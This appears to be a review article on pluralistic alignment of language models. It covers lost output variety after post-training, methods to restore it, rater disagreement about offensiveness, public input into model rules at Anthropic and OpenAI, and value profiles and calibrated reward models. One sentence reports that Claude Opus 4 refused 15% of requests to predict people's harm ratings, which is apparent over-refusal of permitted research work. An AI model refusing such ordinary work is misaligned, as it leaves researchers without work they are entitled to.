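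For the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the likely answers. For each later answer, it does better by using the earlier ones to infer whose opinions, or what kind of poem, it is predicting.

The method preserves variety through its loss, which for each real answer in the data is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the population that splits 50/30/20, a model that gives the answers in those proportions has an average loss of 1.03, the lowest possible, while one that gives them 95/4/1 has an average loss of 1.91. Under RLHF, the model that gives A 95% of the time would have the higher average score.

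The table shows averages across the three families. The first row gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, which is 0 when they match. The other rows give the number of different valid answers a model produced in 100 attempts.

| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
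| Different valid answers, from a description alone | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different valid answers, from a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Spectrum Tuning restored all of the lost agreement with human opinion and added slightly more. The tuned model usually equalled the pretrained model on steerability and sometimes beat it. It also recovered much of the ability to follow instructions, giving valid answers more than 60% of the time when it had only a description.

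The results for ordinary conversation are less impressive. Human judges assessed Gemma's answers to two sets of open-ended requests. On one set, the Spectrum-tuned version produced more usable variety than either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model. On the other, it did no better than the pretrained model with a few examples in its prompt, and it often failed to meet requirements such as "in five words". The Spectrum-tuned version's general ability was similar to the pretrained model's and lower than the instruction-tuned model's. It is therefore better for simulating a population or generating ideas, but it can't yet replace a good assistant.

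### Questions the model has not seen

A developer cannot survey the public on every question a user might ask, so a model that matches public opinion is useful only if the match extends to new questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on the distribution of Americans' answers to about 1,000 of 1,506 survey questions and evaluating it on some of the rest.

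Before training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22, on a measure that also accounts for how far apart the options are. After training, it was 0.12 on the questions in the training data and 0.13 on new ones. Making the model's choices more random, by the same amount for every question, reduced the distance only to 0.17. More randomness makes a model's most likely answer less likely, but it cannot correct the model when the public's most common answer is a different one.

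Jo had assigned the questions at random, so some of the new ones probably resembled questions in the training data. In a harder test, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on seven others. The match improved for almost every pair of topics, and most for related ones. For example, training on questions about politics greatly improved the match on questions about trust in institutions.

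The training also lowered the model's scores on a general knowledge test, possibly because both tasks involved choosing a letter. Jo then trained a separate copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people said. This copy did better on the knowledge test but lost the ability to tell a joke. It would ask "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" and stop before the punchline, probably because the game's answers are only a few words long and it had learned to stop early. Its jokes were still more varied than those of the original model, which mostly told the same one about a librarian. A larger model might not be so fragile, but a developer who measures only variety could miss a serious loss of capability.

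### Accepting a view and letting it survive

A model might describe opposing views fairly but still prefer that everyone shared its own. Nurit Novis-Deutsch and two colleagues at the University of Haifa examined this possibility in *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026), which compares four chatbots with 335 people. The chatbots were GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Israel National News. All four date from 2024, so the results don't describe current models.

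The questionnaire, *The magic wand survey*, describes 12 pairs of people who differ, such as Anne, who believes that murderers deserve the death penalty, and Bethany, who believes that nobody should ever be executed. Respondents say which person they identify with, whether both could hold legitimate opinions, and how likely they would be to wave a magic wand that painlessly made everyone think like the person they chose. Each chatbot completed the questionnaire 30 times.

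The four chatbots were significantly more willing than people to say that both sides of a disagreement could be legitimate. Overall, they were about as willing as people to leave the disagreement in place, but they were notably less willing on some moral issues. Most chose to convert supporters of the death penalty to the opposing view. Gemini was the most pluralistic and GPT-4o the least.

Using the wand is not always intolerant. One of the other pairs is a professional thief and a man who works for his living, and a decent person might happily use the wand on the thief. Another is a villager who wants to keep a religious minority out of the swimming pool and one who does not. The chatbots also had to give numbers without explaining them, and their answers about an imaginary wand are weak evidence of how they would treat a real user who supports the death penalty. Even so, the contrast suggests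 that asking a model to describe both sides is not enough to test pluralism.

### When variety is wanted

Nobody wants a varied answer to the question of who runs Microsoft. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that researchers have talked past one another because variety is good for some purposes and bad for others, and distinguishes four:

- *Factual tasks* call for the same correct answer each time. Variety here means error, although the wording can change.
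- *User-serving tasks*, such as brainstorming and fiction, usually call for variety. Recommendations are a partial exception, because they should suit the user's established tastes.
- *Representational tasks* call for variety because a model that always describes the majority's customs or values leaves everyone else out.
- *Safety tasks* call for the same safe behaviour however a user phrases the request.

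One request can involve several of these. If someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the model should be consistent about drug interactions and dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments. Writing the five jokes about clergy is mainly a user-serving task, and a comedian who asks again wants new jokes. Dhingra's framework helps a developer decide where to look for a harmful loss of variety. It gives no standard for how much variety is enough, or for which purpose should take priority when two conflict.

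Dhingra also separates variety between answers from variety within a single answer. A model that gives everyone the same balanced summary of the abortion debate has no variety between answers, yet it may express every major view. It would fail on measures of mode collapse, although Overton pluralism requires this kind of summary. Many current models favour such summaries, but leave a lot out. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) scored models on how well their answers represented the range of reasonable views, and the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect.

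### Capability or method

Models lose some variety as they become more capable, because they make fewer errors. A pretrained model that gives six different wrong answers to a problem has more variety than one that always answers correctly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to separate this loss from narrowing among correct answers. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, and compared the meanings of 16 answers to each request. On a set of short programming problems, 38% of the lost variety was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% was narrowing among correct answers.

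They also traced where the loss occurred along three training routes. The *Think* route trains the model to reason at length, and the *Instruct* route trains it to answer directly. Both start with supervised fine-tuning, followed by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) and then reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The third route, *RL-Zero*, applies reinforcement learning straight to the pretrained model. The table shows how each stage changed variety across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

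| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate examples from just two other models. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, it lost 78%. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training it on examples from a wider range of sources restored some of that variety. This is good evidence that the choice of data matters and that a developer can partly reverse the loss. Turning off the Think model's reasoning did not restore any variety, so the narrowing was in the model itself rather than a result of reasoning before answering.

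The RL-Zero results suggest that reinforcement learning need not reduce variety, but RL-Zero also taught the model much less. RL-Zero models got between 49% and 61% of school mathematics problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for the Think model. On short stories, none of the three routes produced much better writing while keeping the model's original variety. RL-Zero kept nearly all of it, but GPT-4.1 rated its stories above the pretrained model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct stories were rated above the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but those models lost 63% of their variety.

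Theory does not rule out a model whose output is both valid and varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on tiny models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Standard training made 99.6% of their output valid but left almost no variety. Models fitted to the full range of valid output stayed much closer to that range, but only 43% of their output was valid. Models this simple could not achieve both, but a large language model has far more capacity to learn many good answers without adding bad ones. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model also protects variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it lowers accuracy on the training problems.

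On questions about values, most of the lost range appears to come from the post-training method. These questions have few wrong answers to remove, a one-sentence prompt can bring back missing views, and Spectrum Tuning can restore the proportions in which a population holds different views without making the pretrained model less capable. But nobody has yet shown that one model can match the best assistants at ordinary work and keep the pretrained model's range. Sorensen and colleagues say the two aims may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each, or need to combine two models when a user makes a request.

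## Who finds what offensive, and whose judgement should count

Developers find out what offends people mainly by asking raters, and raters often disagree. One person may read a joke about a bishop as an insult to believers, while another finds it affectionate. To use such ratings in post-training, a developer has to choose whom to ask, how to combine their answers and whether the company can overrule them. Those choices affect whom the finished model offends and how much.

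### Disagreement as information

Researchers who collect offensiveness ratings have usually asked three to five people about each item and kept only the majority's verdict. A panel that small can easily miss a minority view. If 20% of the public finds an answer offensive, three randomly chosen raters will include none of them about half the time ($0.8^3\approx 0.51$), and will include the two needed for a majority only about 10% of the time. A panel of 100 would reveal the minority's view, but a majority vote would still discard it.

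In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) treated disagreement among raters as information instead of error. They took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer, and published every rater's rating along with the rater's age, gender and ethnic group. In the part of the dataset they describe most fully, 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater if that rater saw any harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political partisanship or breach of policy in it. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

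Aroyo and colleagues avoid calling these differences bias, because groups of users may differ in the same ways as groups of raters. They concede that some disagreement comes from carelessness or badly designed questions, and that separating it from sincere differences of opinion will take more work.

DICES covers safety broadly, while D3CODE, a related Google dataset, covers only offence. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) reports that more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated over 4,500 sentences for D3CODE, and that raters in the Global South tended to find more of them offensive. Much of the difference between cultures was associated with how much weight raters gave to care for other people and to purity. Those who gave these moral concerns more weight took offence more readily. In an older dataset, Black raters agreed with the majority significantly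 less often than other raters did, so a model trained on majority verdicts would have learned least from their ratings.

### What 1,095 people thought of the same answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how different ways of handling disagreement change a model. They began with requests about gender, many of them hostile, including the question of why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A seven-billion-parameter model with no safety filtering wrote the answers, sometimes after being told to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

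The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The survey defined toxicity as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups, which is closer to offence than to harm.

People gave different ratings to the same answer in 85.3% of cases. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings. Suppose half the population would choose one point on a five-point scale, a fifth another, and the rest would split evenly among the remaining three. Three random raters would then give differing ratings 86% of the time, even though one rating is the clear favourite.

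Some of the differences followed group lines. The table shows the statistically significant ones, after adjustment for the other characteristics.

| Group | Compared with | Quality rated | Difference in odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% |
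| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% |
| People aged 51 to 60 | People aged 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | −41% |

These percentages describe odds, so the gaps look larger than they would as shares of people. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds for men would mean about 35% of men did. Politics, ethnicity and country made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. The gap between men and women might be smaller on another subject, since every request was about gender.

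Members of the same group often disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group using *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. A developer who knows only that a rater is a woman therefore knows little about what she will find toxic.

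When people rated an answer as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic 21% of the time. Training a model to sound sympathetic may therefore not stop it from giving offence.

### Five ways to handle a split rating

Suppose three people rate how strongly they agree that an answer is toxic. One chooses 5 (strongly agree) and two choose 2 (disagree). A majority vote labels the answer as not toxic. The average is 3, which is neutral. If the developer keeps all three ratings, one in three training signals discourages the model from giving the answer.

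Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used direct preference optimisation to train seven public models on each version. The models had from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored their new answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the models' scores before this training.

| Method | Result in the example | Change in toxicity |
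|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5, 2 and 2 | −0.242 |
| Take the average | 3 | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | 2 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater | 5 or 2 | −0.146 |
| Use only unanimous ratings | Answer left out | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that a model can learn something useful from disagreement among raters, and that majority voting discards this information. A vote also doesn't record how strongly people feel.

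The amount of training data could also explain part of the result. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, so keeping every rating gave the models about three times as much data as keeping one per answer. Requiring unanimity probably left only about 15% of the answers. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. Majority voting may have done badly because three people with five options often choose three different ones, and the method then picks one at random.

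Even if averaging works nearly as well, a developer who wants to protect minorities has a reason to keep the individual ratings. Ratings of 5, 2 and 2 have the same average as three ratings of 3, so the average cannot distinguish an answer that one person in three finds very offensive from one that leaves everybody indifferent.

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on yes-or-no ratings. Ali and colleagues made the yes-or-no version by converting the original ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so it contained less data. People given only two options from the start might have answered differently.

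Models trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness improved less on toxicity (by 0.159) than models trained only to reduce toxicity (by 0.243), and they were no more emotionally aware than models trained for either aim alone. General ability changed little. On 1,000 questions from a standard knowledge test, most versions scored within three points of the original model, some higher and some lower. The largest changes, a loss of 5.5 points and a gain of 4.5, both occurred in the 14-billion-parameter model.

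Ali and colleagues say that inclusive methods improve safety instead of competing with it. Their experiment supports this for small models that began with no filtering and were often rude. It is much weaker evidence that a commercial assistant, which is already polite, would improve as much. GPT-4o-mini, not the participants, rated the trained models, and two human experts who checked 50 answers agreed with it 85% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the models became less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard, but not that more people found them acceptable.

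### Training on one group's ratings

The same doubt about the grader applies to another experiment by Ali and colleagues, who trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar, at 0.046.

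These differences are small but consistent, and they show that the people who rate a model's training data affect its output. They do not show that liberals or White people are better judges. Conservatives and Black participants had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness, so they may define it differently, and GPT-4o-mini's standard may be closer to that of the other groups. To settle this, the researchers would have had to ask conservatives which of the two models they found more emotionally aware.

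### Where people agree about harm

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for the requests that divide people most. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 risky requests, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. They then selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range, and had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of each from 0 to 100. Because the ratings concern harm from requests, they are only indirect evidence about offensive answers.

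People largely agreed about the mildest requests, but disagreed more about those in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One request that divided them was for the objects that the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. A nurse might need this information, but someone at risk of self-harm might also ask for it. People gave higher ratings to requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to those that might cause psychological or social damage. If this holds for answers too, offence will usually be among the less serious concerns.

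The features of a request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' characteristics explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of them. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity, income and the importance of religion had no significant effect on their own. Li and colleagues point out that personal characteristics could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between requests.

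A person's earlier ratings were more useful. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each participant's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 |
| The group's average ratings | 25.4 |
| A written summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
| The person's own ratings | 19.6 |

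The group's average hardly helped, whereas the person's own ratings cut the error by about a quarter. Some of that gain may come from the model learning that one person habitually chooses high numbers and another low ones, rather than learning what either of them cares about. An error of 20 points is still large, and few users would rate 100 requests before asking for help. Claude Opus 4 also refused to make 15% of the predictions in the same test.

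### Who should decide

A developer who can better predict who will object must still decide how much weight each objection deserves. Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, distinguish two goals a developer might have. *Procedural pluralism* brings diverse principles and people into building a model. *Behavioural pluralism* concerns the values that the model expresses when people use it. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate the question of whose preferences set the standard from that of how the model should behave.

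A public vote could produce a model that gives everyone the same one-sided answer, while a handful of engineers could write instructions for a model that presents every major view. The balanced answers that did well in the American survey by Stray and colleagues came from instructions written by researchers, not from a vote. If a small team can produce an acceptable model, there are still two reasons to consult more people. The team may overlook what offends people unlike themselves, and users may be more willing to accept a rule they dislike if people like them had a say in it.

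Experts are consistent and know the rules, but their judgements can differ greatly from other people's. In DICES, Google's in-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that most raters called safe, and 4% safe that most raters called unsafe. A developer who followed the experts would have trained a model to avoid about 105 answers that most raters accepted.

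This may mean that the experts were too strict. They helped to define the raters' guidelines, so they may have been more alert to breaches of company policy that most people would not mind, such as an endorsement of a brand. But they may also have noticed problems that a minority of raters saw and the majority missed. We cannot tell from the totals alone which explanation is right. Expertise is a good reason to overrule the public when an answer might help someone build a bomb, but a weaker one when the question is whether a joke is insulting, since the people who hear the joke know best whether it insulted them.

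A panel of ordinary people avoids some of this, but how much a small group counts depends on how the panel is chosen. In a *representative* panel of 100 people, a group that makes up 5% of the country has five members. In a *balanced* panel with equal numbers from four groups, it has 25. Zhang and colleagues used representative YouGov samples, while Aroyo and colleagues aimed for balance. Neither approach is neutral, because a representative panel reproduces the majority's advantage and a balanced one gives members of small groups extra weight.

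Even careful recruitment can produce an unbalanced sample. Ali and colleagues wanted a politically balanced group, but 54% of their participants were liberal or fairly liberal and 19% were conservative or fairly conservative. Keeping every rating prevents a majority from erasing the minority's views of an answer, but it doesn't correct for liberals having supplied nearly three times as many ratings as conservatives.

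Davani and Prabhakaran suggest finding out which groups see a subject differently and then recruiting more raters from those groups. In their team's simulations, this caught more of the safety problems that minority raters had noticed, without reducing overall precision. This would be a sensible way to prepare a model for jokes about clergy, since a general panel might include no ministers. Someone would still have to decide whether the ministers' objections should determine which jokes the model writes for a comedy club.

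### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have also invited the public to help write a model's rules. In a 2023 Anthropic experiment, researchers used Polis, an online platform for deliberation, to gather the preferences of about 1,000 Americans. They combined these preferences into a "constitution" of written principles and trained a language model to follow it (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

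This gave the participants influence over the principles, but the researchers combined many people's contributions into a single list and chose the training that determined what each principle meant in practice. Two people can both endorse the principle that a model should be respectful and still disagree about whether a joke about a bishop breaks it.

OpenAI instead asked people about models' answers. It had funded outside experiments in public input since May 2023, and then formed a Collective Alignment team to build public views into its products, as OODA Loop reported. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August 2025 the company published the results of a fuller exercise.

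OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own languages. OpenAI selected prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of them, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons.

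The researchers then compared these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. Since the participants had not read the Spec, the researchers had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec's rules. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

An average of 80% could mean that everybody agreed with four rankings in five, or that four-fifths of the participants agreed with every ranking and the rest agreed with none. The second result would be much worse for a company trying to serve everyone. The 80% also measures agreement with GPT-5's interpretation of the Spec, which OpenAI acknowledges was probably affected by the model's earlier training on human preferences.

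The public and the company largely agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The question of inoffensive output is hardest on these subjects because an answer can easily offend someone.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher sometimes noticed things the automated method missed, such as a wish for the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the responses of millions of people.

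OpenAI adopted some of the proposals for the next version of the Spec, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. It had chosen the prompts and the possible answers, and its staff made the final decisions, weighing matters that the participants had not considered, such as whether looser rules would make mass manipulation easier. Proposed changes to the rules with the most authority were the least likely to be adopted. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

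A company has good reasons to keep a veto. The participants judged each answer in isolation, and someone who ranks an erotic story highly has not necessarily considered how to keep it from children. A thousand people recruited for a study also have no mandate from ChatGPT's other users. But if the company can reject any proposal, the exercise consults the public without giving it any power over the outcome. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that collective projects of this kind can fall short of democratic legitimacy even when they go beyond the developers' own values. OpenAI similarly worries that people may find it hard to trust its method because they can't easily follow the automated parts.

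Elected governments have a stronger claim to speak for the public, but official rules about AI output have also led to disputes over who decides what counts as ideological. A company could keep its veto and still go further than OpenAI did by asking a new group to comment on the final wording and publishing its reasons whenever it overruled the group. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

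### Leaving the decision to users

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Pluralism Evaluation Framework* tests whether a model can reflect different cultures when instructed to, and leaves developers and users to decide when it should. In Engelmann and Movva's terms, the framework concerns behaviour, although the organisation also plans to collect stories from many communities and have varied groups of people check its scoring.

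For example, a user might ask how to take khat, whose leaves people in parts of East Africa and Arabia chew as a stimulant. A reply that gives the number of an American drug helpline implies that the user lives somewhere khat is illegal. Under the framework, a better answer would explain how people chew the leaves and describe the social gatherings where they do so. That answer would avoid insulting a Yemeni user but would be less suitable for a teenager in Ohio.

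Whoever writes the scoring rules also has influence. In another example, a user hosting a dinner for Thai in-laws asks whether to bring a gift. In the framework, one answer is criticised for overlooking that the user is the host, but the preferred answer, which recommends fruit or sweets, overlooks this too. The organisation says its rules are unfinished, and it intends to keep some private so that developers can't train models to pass the test.

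OpenAI concluded that probably no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone. It suggested that later work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. Somebody would then have to decide which default a new user gets, and the PluriHarms results suggest that the user's age, ethnicity or politics would be a poor guide.

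## What happens when models are fitted to particular communities

To fit a model to a particular community, a developer can add a sentence to the prompt, train separate models on the community's writing, or use a method in between. In tests so far, the methods that change a model most have not always been the most accurate, and one of the cheapest has done well.

### Naming a perspective in the prompt

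The simplest method is to tell the model whose perspective to take, for example by asking it to answer as a member of a certain religion would. The developer only names the group, and the model relies on what it learned about that group in training. The model's parameters don't change, so deleting the instruction restores the original behaviour.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with answers from different social groups. For each question, a model had to pick the answer most common in a named group, such as people in one region or income bracket. Qwen3-32B picked it 56.6% of the time, GLM-4-32B 56.8% and the smaller Phi-4 51.2%.

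A model can score well on this test by stereotyping. If 55% of a group favours a policy, a model that attributes support to every member gets full marks, although it is wrong about 45% of them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models told to adopt a viewpoint often gave stereotyped or inconsistent answers and missed differences between groups. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) found that models told to reflect diverse perspectives, rather than a single one, often fell back on a rigid template of "on one hand" and "on the other".

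### Inferring values from past judgements

A *value profile* is a short written description of what a person cares about. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a profile from some of a person's ratings, then trained a second model to predict that person's other ratings from the profile. They trained the second model on half the raters and tested it on the other half, whom it had not seen in training.

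The researchers measured how much a profile leaves out by comparing it with the ratings it came from. Suppose the second model's average loss is 1.00 with no information about a rater, 0.90 with the person's past ratings, and 0.92 with only the profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.08, so the profile keeps 80% of the useful information. In the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70%. Three of those datasets cover political opinions, hate speech and the DICES conversations. The raters in the fourth are not individual people, because the researchers treated each value in it as a separate rater.

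Demographics such as age and ethnicity usually added little, even in combination, which fits the earlier finding from PluriHarms that a person's own ratings are a much better guide than their group's average. The exception was the political survey, where party affiliation was so informative that demographics predicted answers better than profiles did.

Sorensen and colleagues also used profiles to sort people into groups. They started with 100 candidate profiles and measured how well each one predicted each rater's judgements. An algorithm then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that best predicted the judgements overall when each rater was assigned the most suitable one. Two groups kept 60% of the useful information in DICES and 51% in the political survey. With eight groups, predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for each rater.

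These groups also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic category did. Two value groups did better than sorting people by country in DICES, four did better than sorting by religiosity in the hate speech data, and four did better than sorting by ideology in the political survey. The political groups largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives. The DICES groups cut across every demographic category and divided mainly between people who tolerated offensive language and people who reacted strongly to it. A developer preparing a model for jokes about clergy might therefore learn more from a few questions about crude humour than from a user's age or nationality.

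The comparison favours value groups in one respect, because the researchers used some of people's ratings to place them in these groups, whereas a demographic category requires no ratings. A developer would have to collect a few judgements from each new user before assigning them to a value group. The hate speech data was also harder to divide, and a few groups kept much less of its useful information.

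Because a profile is in plain language, users could read and correct it. But someone who marked several jokes about bishops as insulting because they thought the jokes were cruel might be unhappy to find that a company has recorded them as devout. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different values could explain the same ratings and that the model may guess wrongly. They did not ask people whether their profiles represent them well, and leave that to future research.

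Predicting someone's judgement is also different from answering their question. In one example, the trained model had to predict whether a person would judge it moral to refuse a vaccine. It put 92% of its probability on "moral" when the person's profile stressed individual liberty, and 94% on "immoral" when the profile stressed the collective good. Good predictions should differ in this way, but a user who values liberty may still want to know how well the vaccine works.

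### Setting the strength of a value

A written profile gives only a rough idea of how strongly a person holds each value. Kim and colleagues tried to control the strength directly by telling ten models to answer as someone who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected something, such as benevolence or security. They tested 32 values on 500 prompts.

To measure the strength of a value in an answer, Kim and colleagues had another model rank the answer among five reference texts whose strength they had already estimated. After three rounds with different reference texts, they converted the rankings into a score from −10 to 10. They preferred ranking because models that scored texts directly disagreed on 48% of texts about even whether the text supported or opposed a value, compared with 29% when models ranked them.

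Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed most in response to the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 changed little, especially when told to reject a value. They stayed close to their default level of benevolence even when told to reject it strongly. A developer may welcome this as a safeguard, but it also limits how far a community can customise the model. In most models, instructions could reduce concern for security more easily than increase it, because it was already high, and support for conformity hardly changed in either direction.

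Combining values was less reliable. The researchers set five values at once: one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive value dominated, and the negative settings usually weakened a value without reversing it. A community that gave the model a detailed list of priorities might therefore get a model that reflects little more than the top one.

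Kim and colleagues also built numerical profiles for 22 American social groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data and put them in the prompt. Compared with prompts that only named the group, accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points for Qwen3, 2.3 for GLM-4 and 4.5 for Phi-4. Part of this gain probably comes from the extra data, since the profiles used the groups' real answers. Accuracy also fell for some types of group, even though the averages rose. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% for regional ones.

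### Reward models that split as raters do

All of these methods work through the prompt. A developer can instead change post-training by replacing the single reward model of RLHF with a set of reward models whose rankings differ as often as people's do. Halpern and colleagues call such a set *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, seven of ten equally weighted reward models should score A higher.

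The definition in Halpern and colleagues allows unequal weights and some error. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the first answer in a pair, and $\hat p$ the total weight of the reward models that prefer it. The calibration error is the average of

$$(\hat p-p)^2$$

over many requests and pairs of answers. In the 70/30 example, a single reward model that always sides with the majority has an error of $(1-0.7)^2=0.09$. Three equally weighted models, two of which prefer A, have an error of about 0.001.

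Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, but a fairly small set can come close. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen raters, the expected error on a pair would be $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 copies, the expected error would be at most 0.01, regardless of the population's size.

In practice nobody has a rater's complete preferences to copy, so Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They start with comparisons that several people have judged and keep the exact split of votes. They train one reward model to match the splits, then train the next on the remaining error. After each addition they adjust all the weights. The method doesn't require data on who cast each vote or which group each voter belongs to.

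They tested sets of up to eight reward models, built from Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. Two to four models were enough to get a lower error than any single reward model that always picks a winner, and the improvement levelled off at around six. For the largest dataset, they used scores from other models in place of human votes.

This is a weak baseline, because an ordinary reward model can also express a 70/30 split through the gap between its scores. A set of reward models has an advantage only in the next stage of training, when policy optimisation against a single reward model can produce an assistant that almost always gives A. A developer with ten reward models could instead train ten assistants, seven of which would favour A. Halpern and colleagues used the reward models to rank 100 possible responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they did not train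 the separate assistants.

The developer must also decide how to use a calibrated set. They could show users every assistant's answer, let each user choose an assistant, or pick one at random according to the weights. In the earlier example, sixty people love A, forty love B, and everyone values the compromise C at 0.9. A set of ten reward models is perfectly calibrated if six rank the answers as the sixty do and four rank them as the forty do. If each assistant gives the answer its reward model ranks highest and users get one at random, they receive A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average value of only 0.52. If users choose their own assistant, everyone gets an answer they value at 1.

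Votes on pairs of answers can also fail to show which answers people like best. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50. The same is true if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the second. A set could therefore match the votes perfectly and still misrepresent what people want most. Halpern and colleagues recommend asking people to rank more than two answers at a time.

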